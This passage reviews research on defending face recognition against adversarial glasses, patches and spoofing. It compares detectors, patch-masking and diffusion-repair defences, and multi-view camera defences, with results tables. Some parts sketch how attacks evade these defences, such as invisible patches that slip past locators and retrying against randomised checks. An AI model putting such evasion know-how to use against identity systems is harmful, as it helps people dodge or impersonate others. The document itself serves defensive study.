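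All six attacks were digital. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool faintly change the pixels, AdvFaces and SemanticAdv concentrate on areas such as the eyes and mouth, and GFLM slightly warps the face. Deb and colleagues considered only dodging, and none of the attacks involved glasses, stickers or masks, whether worn or pasted. The attacks were also designed to evade the recogniser, not the detector or the purifier. FaceGuard's results are therefore comparable to the first two rows of the table above, where even the ordinary detector looked nearly perfect.

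It is also unclear how much the invented attacks helped. Deb and colleagues justify them partly by showing that a detector trained on FGSM fails to recognise PGD, but Wang and colleagues found that such a detector recognised PGD almost perfectly. Different attack or training settings may explain the discrepancy. Both groups agree that detectors can fail badly on attacks unlike those they trained on, and opaque glasses are very different from a faint perturbation.

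Kilany and Mahfouz's survey lists six other detectors that, like FaceGuard, were tested only against digital perturbations.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

Many face recognition systems already have a different kind of detector, which looks for people who hold up a photograph, replay a video or wear a mask of somebody else's face. This is called presentation attack detection, or anti-spoofing. Researchers have also tried to build single models that detect both these attacks and digital ones. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, name UniFAD, from the researchers behind FaceGuard, as the first such model. In 2024, Liu and others released UniAttackData, a dataset for these models that covers 14 types of attack.

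Its successor, UniAttackData+, is the largest public dataset for this purpose. Liu and colleagues say it contains 18,250 real videos of 2,875 people and 679,097 fake videos. The fakes cover 54 types of attack, 14 physical and 40 digital, which they say include almost all known types. The table lists the attack types.

| Attack | Types | Computed to mislead a model? | Worn on the face? |
|---|---|---|---|
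| Printed photographs | 2 | No | No |
| Videos replayed on a screen | 3 | No | No |
| Paper faces with holes cut in them | 6 | No | Held in front of it |
| Transparent, plaster and resin masks | 3 | No | Yes |
| Face swaps, edited features and animated faces | 17 | No | No |
| Adversarial examples | 16 | Yes | No |
| Faces from image generators | 7 | No | No |

Only 16 of the 54 types are adversarial examples, and all 16 are digital. Eleven of them, including PGD and AutoAttack, change pixels directly, and the other five change higher-level features of the image. The masks in the dataset are worn, but they imitate a face and carry no computed pattern, so the dataset contains no adversarial accessories.

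*UniAttackData+*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, reports a 2025 challenge based on the dataset, which attracted 137 teams, 12 of which reached the final. The organisers ranked them by the average of the share of attacks missed and the share of real faces rejected. The winner, Facevengers, had an average error of 0.144%, followed by TeleAI with 0.178% and AKLab with 0.53%. The last-placed finalist had 32.81%.

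These scores don't measure how well the detectors recognise adversarial examples, because the test contained none. The organisers wanted to know whether detectors trained on simple attacks could recognise more advanced ones, so they put the adversarial examples, paper attacks and edited faces in the training and validation data and tested only on masks and generated faces.

Even for those attacks, some of the best scores need careful interpretation. TeleAI created extra training images with PuLID, ConsistentID and InstantID, three of the generators used to make test images that were meant to be unfamiliar. AKLab started from 13 faces it knew to be real, found the group of test images that most resembled them, and labelled the 100 nearest as real. This method needs many images at once, so it wouldn't work on a payment terminal that checks one customer at a time.

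Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, later trained and tested their detector on a smaller part of the same dataset. They report an average error of 28.09%, the lowest of the six methods they compared. Their training and test images differed from the challenge's, so this doesn't show that their method is worse than the winner's. But it suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up, and that 0.144% is a poor guide to what such detectors can generally achieve.

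The attacks in the dataset also existed before the teams built their detectors, so none of them could have been adaptive.

### Matching and detection in one model

Running a detector alongside a recogniser takes extra computing power, which is a problem on a phone. Kunwar and Rattani (2025), in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection*, combined the two in one network. They trained a large transformer to recognise faces, then froze it and attached a detector with about 1.2 million parameters, roughly 1% the size of the recogniser.

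Kunwar and Rattani attached a detector to a frozen face recognition network. In a test on deepfakes, the detector was right on 74.7% of images when attached to the final layer and 97.2% when attached to a middle layer. This is probably because the final layers keep what identifies a person and discard the fine texture that the detector needs. When Kunwar and Rattani retrained the whole network for detection instead of freezing it, its face-matching accuracy fell from 99.43% to 95.03% on one dataset and from 95.23% to 86.50% on another.

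Kunwar and Rattani then tested the detector on physical attacks it hadn't seen in training. It was right 80.1% of the time on average, and 98.1% on paper masks. But its two worst results, on novelty glasses (60.9%) and paper glasses (59.1%), were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to how little of the face the paper glasses change. These figures may be slightly too high, because they picked the best of 18 layers using results from the same collection of images.

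The paper glasses had no computed pattern, and no test used adversarial examples or an attack aimed at the detector, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial accessories. A computed pattern could be easier to detect if it is bright and strange, or harder if the attacker designs it to look dull. Still, the result suggests that a general anti-spoofing model may not catch adversarial glasses.

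The detector was right 74.2% of the time on the cosmetic make-up category, which the test collection counts as an attack. If a bank used the same definition, each correct answer could mean turning away a customer for wearing make-up.

### A flagged face still needs a decision

Detection is a weaker defence than robustness because a detector can only warn that something is wrong. The system must then identify the wearer some other way or leave them unidentified, whereas a robust recogniser would identify them despite the glasses.

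How much this matters depends on whether anyone can ask the person to take the object off. A phone or payment terminal can refuse to continue until they do. This delays an honest user by a few seconds and stops an impersonator, who no longer matches the target without the glasses. On such devices, a reliable detector is therefore nearly as good as a robust recogniser.

The system must require a bare face, though, rather than just allow another try. The random tiles are cut differently each time, so every try gives the attacker another chance of getting through. In the test where the attacker knew the detector's parameters, 36.5% of glasses got through. If each try were independent, 74% would get through within three tries. The real figure would be lower, because the detector would catch some patterns every time, but the attacker would still gain from trying again.

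People also can't always remove what is on their face. A hospital visitor may have to keep a mask on, and few people would wash off their make-up to pay by face recognition. Kilany and Mahfouz describe an attack called ProjAttacker, which projects a pattern of light onto the face, so the person has nothing to take off.

Surveillance is different because the camera usually watches people who haven't asked to be recognised. If the detector flags someone walking through a station in adversarial glasses, the operator knows that a suspicious person passed by but not who it was. The wearer has largely succeeded in avoiding recognition unless a guard is close enough to stop them, and a guard can't stop everyone if the detector also flags a few per cent of honest passers-by.

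However, asking people to remove an accessory can sometimes prevent dodging. Kilany and Mahfouz mention that governments use face verification to stop people obtaining several identity documents under different names. Someone attempting this wants to avoid matching their earlier photograph, like the person in the station, but an official at a counter can tell them to take their glasses off.

Where nobody can ask the person to remove the accessory, the operator has to identify them from the flagged image alone. FaceGuard's purifier tries to make this possible for faint perturbations, which leave the face visible. Opaque frames or a mask hide part of the face completely, so the system has to ignore the covered part or estimate what it looks like.

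## Can the suspicious part of the face be masked or repaired?

A system that can't ask someone to take off their glasses can still try to remove the glasses from the photograph. Most defences of this kind locate the patch, replace the pixels there, and pass the result to the recogniser:

$$x_{def}=(1-\hat M)\cdot x+\hat M\cdot c$$

Here x is the photograph and M̂ is the system's estimate of the mask M that marks the accessory. The filling c can be black, grey or a newly generated piece of face. If M̂ is right, nothing the attacker printed reaches the recogniser. If M̂ is too small, part of the pattern remains, and if it is too large, the system discards parts of the face it could have used.

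### Finding the patch

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), from 2019, looks for regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) explain in *RADAP*. It relies on computed patches packing many such differences into a small area, so it needs no examples of attacks. But eyelashes and hair also have sharp edges, so LGS can smooth them too, and an attacker can compute a smoother pattern to evade it.

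Segment and Complete (SAC, 2022) trains a segmenter, a network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to a patch. It then completes the mask, so a patch the segmenter only partly found can still be removed whole. Liu and colleagues say this helps against adaptive attacks but works badly against several scattered patches. PatchZero (2023) also detects patches pixel by pixel and sets those pixels to zero. Dutta and Zhang (2025) note in *IAP* that it uses adversarial training too.

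PatchCleanser does not need to locate the patch because it tries masks all over the image. This can prove that a patch cannot change the prediction, but *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) points out that PatchCleanser needs to know the patch's size in advance.

### How RADAP works

Liu and colleagues designed RADAP for faces. It blanks out any region its segmenter marks as suspicious, so it also needs a recogniser that works when part of the face is missing. The team trains both networks on irregular shapes, because accessories have more varied outlines than the rectangles that earlier methods used.

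To make a shape, they start with random strengths for waves of every frequency, from broad ones that span the image to fine ripples. They weaken the ripples, turn the mixture back into an image, which looks like soft grey clouds, and keep the brightest part:

$$G=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\mathrm{Re}\big(\mathrm{IDFT}(Z/\nu^{\delta})\big)\Big),\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G_{ij} \text{ is among the } \lambda HW \text{ largest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

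Z holds the random strengths, ν is the frequency, and δ controls how much the ripples are weakened. IDFT is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves into an image. Re keeps the real part, Norm rescales the values, and λ is the share of the H × W image that the shape covers. The result is one or more blobs with irregular edges.

RADAP uses these shapes in its first two steps and adds two more:

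1. **FCutout.** The recogniser trains on faces with a random shape cut out. The shape can cover anything from none of the image to all of it.
2. **F-patch.** The segmenter trains on shapes covering 2% to 30% of the image, filled with patterns from a PGD attack. The attack runs for anywhere between 1 and 1,000 steps, so the segmenter sees both half-finished and fully developed patterns.
3. **An edge-aware loss.** Mistakes near the edge of the patch count for more when the segmenter trains.
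4. **Split-and-fill.** The system tidies the segmenter's mask in a way that should make it harder to manipulate.

The edge-aware loss is an ordinary cross-entropy with a weight on each pixel:

$$L=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta(\nabla M)_{ij}}\big[M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\big]$$

M is the true mask, and ∇M measures how abruptly it changes at each pixel. Away from the patch's edge, ∇M is 0 and the weight is 1. Along a straight edge, the filter that Liu and colleagues use gives ∇M = 4. With their setting of β = 1, the weight there is e⁴, so a mistake counts about 55 times as much as one away from the edge.

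The segmenter in every learned locator is itself a neural network, so a pattern can fool it as well as the recogniser. Split-and-fill addresses this weakness by dividing the 112 × 112 mask into an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. If the segmenter has flagged more than 14 of a square's 196 pixels, the system masks the whole square; otherwise it masks none of it. If an attacker hides 90% of a patch from the segmenter and the remaining flagged pixels are evenly spread, a square wholly inside the patch still has about 20 of them, so the system still masks it.

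### RADAP on 100 known people

Liu and colleagues first tested RADAP on a closed set of 100 people from VGGFace2, with a small recogniser called MobileFaceNet. The attacker knew the recogniser but not the defence, and tried to avoid being recognised. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the system identified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask | Irregular shapes |
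|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| DOA | 80.1 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| LGS | 87.6 | 47.3 | 60.8 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| SAC | 93.0 | 30.8 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 21.8 |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 94.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 78.9 |
| RADAP | 94.0 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 69.8 |

SAC handles stickers and masks well but often fails on glasses, whose thin, open shape is harder to find and complete. RADAP does not have this weakness, and with three other recognisers it was right on 86% to 90% of photographs with glasses. It did about as well against impersonation as against dodging, although its segmenter was trained only on dodging attacks.

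Most of the gain on glasses came from training on irregular shapes. Without the edge-aware loss, a segmenter trained on rectangles gave 78.6% accuracy on glasses, and one trained on irregular shapes gave 91.2%. Adding the loss raised the second figure only to 91.4%. The loss helped much more when the training patches were rectangles, raising accuracy on irregular shapes from 65.9% to 77.6%.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that RADAP is more accurate on clean photographs than the undefended model. The improvement comes from FCutout, not from masking. The recogniser trained with FCutout scored 94.1% on its own, so adding the segmenter lowers clean accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. An operator could get most of the improvement without the rest of the defence.

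The test patterns were also milder than real accessories can be. The attack could change each pixel of the photograph by at most 30% of the full range, whereas a printed frame can turn a skin-coloured pixel black. The segmenter might find a bolder pattern more easily, but any part it missed would do more damage.

### RADAP on new people

For open-set verification, Liu and colleagues paired the same segmenter with recognisers trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They tested on LFW with the threshold set to accept one stranger in 1,000. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the system still accepted.

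| Recogniser and loss | RADAP, no attack | RADAP, glasses | RADAP, face mask | SAC, glasses | LGS, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet, ArcFace | 98.0 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| MobileFaceNet, MagFace | 98.1 | 76.0 | 66.9 | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| MobileFaceNet, MV-Softmax | 98.0 | 84.1 | 68.3 | 0.3 | 42.2 |
| IResNet50, MV-Softmax | 99.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 | 6.5 | 73.7 |
| Swin-T, MV-Softmax | 99.5 | 97.7 | 93.2 | 2.2 | 97.1 |

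With the small ArcFace model, about a quarter of dodgers in glasses and a third of those in masks still escaped recognition. Larger recognisers did far better, but the attack on the one in the last row may have been weak, because LGS, a much weaker defence elsewhere, did almost as well there as RADAP. Results for undefended open-set models would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues give none. The figures cover only dodging, because they count only pairs of images of the same person.

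### An attacker who knows about the segmenter

Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker the segmenter's parameters, but only for dodging in the closed-set test. The segmenter's last step turns each pixel's probability into a yes or no, so they used a smooth substitute for that step when calculating the gradient.

| Defence | Glasses, ordinary attack | Glasses, adaptive attack | Face mask, ordinary attack | Face mask, adaptive attack |
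|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 47.3 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| SAC | 30.8 | 14.4 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 91.4 | 16.5 | 87.5 | 4.6 |
| RADAP | 84.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 81.8 |

The segmenter is excellent, but without split-and-fill it is nearly useless once an attacker knows its parameters. Adding split-and-fill keeps accuracy almost unchanged in that case, either because the defence works or because the attack failed to find a weakness in it.

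The adaptive attack may have been too weak. Split-and-fill makes a second yes-or-no decision, for each square, and Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute only for the first. Without a substitute for both, the attacker can't use the gradient to get a square below 14 flagged pixels. The adaptive attack also did slightly worse than the ordinary one against SAC on irregular shapes (SAC was right on 26.3% of photographs under the adaptive attack and 21.8% under the ordinary one), although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. A harder test would use the joint objective given earlier, with a term that penalises flagged pixels square by square. Until someone tries that, the 82.9% is best read as an upper limit.

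### How DIFFender finds and repairs a patch

DIFFender fills in the suspicious part of the face instead of leaving a gap. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *DIFFender*, and Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues call DIFFender the first defence against patches to use a text-guided diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and can generate new images from noise by following a written prompt.

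An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the whole photograph and then removes it, which is meant to remove faint perturbations too. Kang and colleagues found that this fails on patches, because enough noise to remove the patch also destroys the rest of the picture. At a noise ratio of about 0.5, however, the rest of the image came back intact while the patch came out differently each time. They think this happens because diffusion models learn what real images look like, and a computed pattern or an oddly placed sticker doesn't match what they learned.

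DIFFender uses this difference to find the patch:

1. Add noise to the photograph at a ratio of 0.5.
2. Estimate the clean image in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. Do this three times, average the differences between the two estimates, and mark the pixels where the average is large.
4. Smooth and slightly enlarge the marked region so that it covers the patch's edges.
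5. Run the full diffusion process to paint new content into the region, with a prompt such as "clean".

The finished version replaces the written prompts with lists of numbers learned from eight attacked images. Training adjusts these numbers so that the mask matches the true patch and the repaired image matches the original, both in its pixels and in the features a network extracts from it. The diffusion model does not change. All eight images came from one attack on everyday objects, and the researchers did not retune the prompts for faces.

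### DIFFender on LFW

Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender with FaceNet on LFW against two attacks. GDPA uses a generator network to choose the pattern and its position. RHDE takes real stickers, such as cartoon characters, and searches for the place on the face where they disrupt recognition most. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 56.3 | 42.8 |
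| JPEG compression | 44.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| LGS | 60.9 | 71.9 | 53.5 |
| SAC | 100 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| Jedi | 100 | 74.2 | 43.9 |
| DIFFender, empty prompts | 100 | 79.3 | 57.2 |
| DIFFender | 100 | 81.1 | 60.7 |

The Jedi defence looks for regions where the pixels are unusually disordered. Like SAC, it did almost as well as DIFFender against GDPA but hardly helped against RHDE. RHDE uses real stickers, which don't look like computed noise, so a locator that searches for noise misses them. DIFFender did clearly better against RHDE, though about two in five photographs still fooled the system.

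Wei and colleagues tested on 512 images chosen because the undefended model already got them right, so that model's clean accuracy is 100% by design. DIFFender's 100% means only that it introduced no errors on those images. With a sample this size, it could still cause errors on up to about 0.6% of such photographs. The selection also leaves out the difficult photographs where a small alteration would be most likely to change the decision. LGS did better on faces attacked with GDPA than on clean ones, which is hard to explain and is another reason not to rely on small differences in this table.

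Neither attack on faces was adaptive. Wei and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ImageNet photographs of objects. With DIFFender, the classifiers labelled 72% to 94% of those images correctly, depending on the attack and the classifier. The attacks on faces were much weaker, since around half of them failed even against the undefended model.

DIFFender's designers describe its running time in steps, not seconds. Finding a patch takes only single-step estimates, while repairing it takes the full diffusion process, so the system can save time by repairing only images in which it finds a patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, measured over a second per image with their own version of DIFFender. That delay would probably be acceptable at a payment terminal, but it would be a problem for a camera watching a crowd, particularly if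 ordinary glasses and scarves also triggered the repair.

### What a gap or a repair does to identity

Blanking and repairing both destroy information, which harms face recognition more than most other image recognition tasks. A classifier can still tell different kinds of object apart with a tenth of the picture missing, but a face recogniser relies on the smaller differences between people. The area around the eyes matters most for this, and glasses cover it.

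Liu and colleagues measured how much blanking reduces accuracy. They gave the system the true mask, so it blanked every altered pixel and no others. Any accuracy it then lost was due only to the missing pixels.

| Recogniser's training | Whole face | Glasses blanked | Stickers blanked | Face mask blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 62.0 |
| With rectangles cut out | 93.0 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 83.1 |
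| With irregular shapes cut out (FCutout) | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 |

An ordinary recogniser loses 25 percentage points when the glasses region is blanked out, even with a perfect locator, while one trained on irregular gaps loses less than 3. Much of the loss therefore comes from the recogniser's unfamiliarity with gaps, and training can prevent it. But the operator has to retrain the recogniser, so RADAP can't simply be added to an existing system. These figures also come from 100 known people, who are easier to tell apart than strangers.

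Repairing the suspicious region, unlike leaving it blank, can add false evidence about a person's identity. A diffusion model that fills in a pair of eyes will generate eyes that suit the rest of the face, but it has no information about what this person's eyes look like. The result can be a convincing picture of somebody else. If the model tends to generate similar eyes for everyone, strangers may also look more alike, which would raise the number of false matches.

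The LFW results don't show how serious this is. DIFFender's clean accuracy of 100% could mean that its repairs preserve identity, or that it rarely found anything to repair on a clean face. When it fails on an attacked face, it could have missed the patch or changed the face's identity during repair. A direct test would hide the glasses region in unattacked photographs, repair it, and measure the distance between the repaired and original embeddings.

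Wei and colleagues compared repairing the suspicious region with blanking it, but on ImageNet rather than on faces. Repair raised accuracy under attack by about 1 to 5.5 percentage points. ImageNet is a favourable test for repair because the task is to identify what a picture shows, and an invented tree branch serves that purpose as well as the real one. In face recognition, invented eyes are useful only if they resemble the right person's.

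### Patches that don't look like patches

All these locators assume that a patch stands out from its surroundings. Dutta and Zhang set out to compute patches that don't. Their attack, Invisible Adversarial Patches (IAP), first chooses where to put the patch by scoring every possible position:

$$G(i,j)=\sum_{(k,l)\in\text{patch at }(i,j)}\frac{J(k,l)}{S(k,l)}$$

J is high where a pixel strongly affects the model's decision, and S is high where people would easily notice a change, as on smooth surfaces. The best position therefore has a strong effect on the decision and a lot of texture. The attack starts from the original pixels there and changes them gradually, with a penalty for visible differences. It scales each pixel's three colour values together, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue.

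In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time. They picked out a simpler faint patch, which changed pixels by at most 16 levels, 94.5% of the time.

Dutta and Zhang then tested the patches against six defences, using ImageNet photographs with 14% of each image covered. An attack succeeded if the classifier still labelled the image a toaster after the defence had been applied. These are the success rates, in per cent, against three of the defences.

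| Patch | SAC | DIFFender | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold pattern (Google Patch) | 2.7 | 35.5 | 46.8 |
| Faint pattern, up to 16 levels | 11.6 | 95.7 | 68.2 |
| Invisible pattern (IAP) | 100 | 99.8 | 78.6 |

SAC stopped nearly all of the bold patches but none of the invisible ones. This is worse for the defences because the attack wasn't adaptive. Dutta and Zhang computed the invisible patches against the classifier alone, and they got through because they were inconspicuous.

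They also attacked face models that had to recognise ten people. The wearer passed for a chosen person in an average of 94.5% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the network. But they used no defence in that test, and RADAP was not among the six defences in their other test. Invisible patches would probably escape at least some locators on faces too, but this is a guess.

It is less clear how much this matters for accessories. Faint changes are difficult to print, as the 2016 experiments with printed patterns showed, and glasses are visible when worn. Dutta and Zhang's printed patches caused errors in 70% of cases on five kinds of object, but those patches started from the image of a sticker, and any wrong answer would do. The immediate danger is to systems that accept uploaded photographs, though glasses with a dull, ordinary-looking pattern may also be harder to detect than the bright ones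 used in most tests.

### The 2025 comparison on object detectors

Designers of these defences tend to choose which attacks to test them against, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 patch defences, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. They tested the defences on object detectors, which find people in a scene, and not on face recognisers. Most of the patches were designed to hide a person from the detector.

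Their main measure is average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. This table gives the mean score over 11 detectors. The figures for clean images come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 89.4 |
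| PAD | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 86.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 86.6 |

DIFFender came last of the nine defences in this comparison, behind LGS, which is five years older. This ranking may understate how well it works, because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it. Still, a method that gets the best results in its own paper won't necessarily do well elsewhere.

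Two of the findings support choices made in RADAP. First, retraining SAC on the researchers' more varied collection of patches raised its score on a rectangular patch called AdvCloak from 4.2 to 71.3, even though the collection did not include AdvCloak. Second, the choice of fill for the masked area made little difference. Black did slightly better than grey, and repair helped some defences and hurt others. That result may not carry over to faces, since a detector only has to find a person, not identify them.

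Zheng and colleagues also found that locating patches accurately didn't guarantee a good defence. NAPGuard located them most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite being only average at locating patches. Researchers testing a face defence should therefore report how many people the system recognises correctly, not just how closely the defence's masks fit the patches.

Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences, although defences that used complex or random models, or relied on properties common to all patches, resisted them relatively well. Even these results may overstate the defences' robustness. For SAC, DIFFender, NutNet and two others, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the defences' own papers, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that such attacks are often too weak.

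They also photographed 30 printed patches from different distances and angles. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Face recognition on phones and at border gates uses this view.

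## Does viewing the face from several angles help?

A system that can photograph the face again from another angle has more evidence than one that sees it only straight on. The wearer is the same person in every view, while a pattern computed for one view may stop working in the next. Embodied Active Defense (EAD), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the system choose where the camera moves. (This is not the group that designed DOA.)

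### One episode

EAD has a perception model, which keeps a running estimate of the person's identity, and a policy model, which chooses the next viewpoint. Both use embeddings from an ordinary ArcFace network, which stays unchanged. Suppose someone in adversarial glasses claims to be an enrolled customer:

1. The camera photographs the face, and the ArcFace network computes an embedding.
2. The perception model, a transformer, turns this into a first estimate of the person's identity, which is also an embedding. If the glasses work, it is close to the customer's.
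3. The policy model outputs a rotation, for example 10 degrees to the left and 5 degrees up.
4. The camera moves and takes a second photograph. The transformer combines both embeddings into a revised estimate, and the policy model chooses another rotation.
5. After four photographs, the system compares the latest estimate with the customer's enrolled photograph and accepts the person if the cosine is above the threshold, which was 0.24 in this experiment.

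The camera can turn about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. Yang and colleagues, who extended the method in 2025, say they limit the angles so that the system can't "cheat" by moving to where the patch is out of sight.

### Training on simulated faces

Training adjusts both models to reduce the recognition error on faces with patches:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{p}L(\hat y_t,y)\Big],\qquad \{\hat y_t,b_t\}=f_\theta(o'_t,b_{t-1}),\quad a_t\sim\pi_\phi(b_t)$$

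Here x is a face, y is the person's identity, and p is a patch. At step t, o′ is the photograph with the patch in it, b is the information kept from all the photographs so far, ŷ is the estimated identity, and a is the next camera movement. The perception model f has parameters θ, and the policy model π has parameters φ.

The policy model learns to choose informative views because the error at the next step depends on the view, even though the formula has no explicit term for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues show that, for a related loss and assuming unlimited data and model capacity, the best policy always picks the view that most reduces the entropy of y. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero when only one identity is possible and highest when all are equally likely.

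This training requires images that show how a small camera movement changes the picture, which ordinary photographs can't provide. Wu and colleagues used EG3D, a network that generates faces viewable from different angles. For each CelebA photograph, they searched for the generator input that best reproduced it, then rendered the resulting face from other angles. They trained on 2,500 people, first with random camera movements and then with the policy model. They added patches of random noise, covering 10% of the image, to 40% of the training data.

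Rendering the simulated faces changes some of what ArcFace uses to recognise a person. The average cosine between a rendered view and the original photograph was 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

### Results against defences that use one photograph

Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs of faces and attack success on about 100. The patches covered 8% of the image. The ordinary attack in the table is 3DAdv, which uses multi-angle glasses. All figures are percentages.

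| Defence | Clean accuracy | 3DAdv, dodging | 3DAdv, impersonation | Adaptive, dodging | Adaptive, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 100 | 100 |
| JPEG compression | 90.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 99.0 |
| LGS | 83.5 | 77.9 | 30.6 | 78.9 | 38.4 |
| SAC, trained on noise patches | 86.8 | 78.6 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 48.0 |
| SAC, trained on computed patches | 80.6 | 85.8 | 22.1 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
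| PatchZero, trained on noise patches | 87.6 | 57.1 | 45.8 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| PatchZero, trained on computed patches | 85.9 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 69.4 | 61.0 |
| DOA | 79.6 | 95.5 | 89.9 | 95.5 | 89.9 |
| EAD | 90.5 | 13.7 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 8.3 |

EAD has the best result in every column. The MIM, EoT and GenAP attacks did even worse against it, succeeding at most 5.1% of the time. However, Wu and colleagues sometimes swap the dodging and impersonation figures for 3DAdv, so the 13.7% and 7.2% may be reversed.

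The comparison is also uneven, because EAD gets four photographs of each face and the other defences get one. PatchZero might do much better if it cleaned and combined four views, but nobody tested this.

EAD is less effective against larger patches, at least for dodging. When Wu and colleagues increased the patch from 8% to 12% of the image, 3DAdv's success rate against EAD rose from 13.7% to 34.8% for dodging, but only to 10.4% for impersonation. PatchZero trained on computed patches did slightly better against dodging at the larger size, with an attack success rate of 30.6%. The stickers in FACESEC covered about 20% of the image, so these results don't show whether EAD would withstand them.

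### Why more views can raise clean accuracy

EAD was right on about 32 more of the 2,000 unattacked pairs than the undefended model. A single photograph may catch the face at an awkward angle, which shifts its embedding. Suppose each view's embedding is the person's true position plus an error e. If the errors have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n views has an error variance of

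$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With four views and unrelated errors, the variance falls to a quarter. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging doesn't help at all.

Wu and colleagues tested versions of EAD with some parts removed. The table gives clean accuracy and the success rate of impersonation attacks.

| System | Clean accuracy | MIM | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view, undefended | 88.9 | 100 | 98.0 |
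| Random views, simple combination | 90.4 | 4.2 | 76.8 |
| Random views, trained perception model | 90.2 | 18.1 | 30.8 |
| Chosen views, trained perception model | 89.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| The same, trained with noise patches (full EAD) | 90.5 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

Combining random views gives almost the same clean accuracy as full EAD, so the improvement comes from having more photographs rather than from choosing them well. The improvement is also small. EAD raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while JPEG compression, which adds no information, raised it by 1.1. In a separate test on turned faces, the undefended model scored 98.4% and EAD 99.3%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why both scored so much higher in that test.

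Simply combining the views stops nearly all the MIM attacks, which weren't designed to work from several angles. It largely fails against 3DAdv, as the formula would suggest if the glasses push the embedding in a similar direction from every view. The forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues tested also kept working while its wearers moved their heads within 15 degrees. EAD is therefore useful against serious attacks because of its trained perception model and its choice of views.

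### The 2025 extension

Yang and colleagues found that EAD's camera often returned to views it had already seen, because the policy model looked only one step ahead. Their version, Reinforced Embodied Active Defense (REIN-EAD), takes 16 views and aims for the best result at the end:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{p}\big[L(\hat y_H,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\hat y_H)\big]$$

H is the last step, and the second term penalises an uncertain final answer, with λ setting its weight. The policy model learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying camera movements and favouring those that earn a higher reward. The reward at each step is the fall in recognition error, with later errors discounted by a factor γ:

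$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma L(\hat y_t,y),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=L(\hat y_0,y)-\gamma^H L(\hat y_H,y)$$

The intermediate errors cancel in the sum, leaving the first error minus the discounted last one. The policy model can't change the first error, so it gets the highest reward by making the last one small. Training doesn't require calculating how each camera movement changes the picture, so developers could in principle train the model with a real camera.

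Yang and colleagues also replaced the noise patches with patches computed in advance against the ArcFace network. This change seems to have mattered more than the extra views. The share of 3DAdv impersonations that got past the 16-view system fell from 12.8% to 7.4% after the change, which is about the same as with the original EAD and its four views.

Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 89.0%. The success rate of dodging attacks with 3DAdv hardly changed, at 13.5% with patches covering 8% of the image and 34.0% with patches covering 12%. The clearest improvement was against adaptive attacks, but those results are hard to interpret.

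All face tests of both versions were simulated. Neither group reports testing a person wearing a printed accessory in front of a real camera.

### What the adaptive attacker could change

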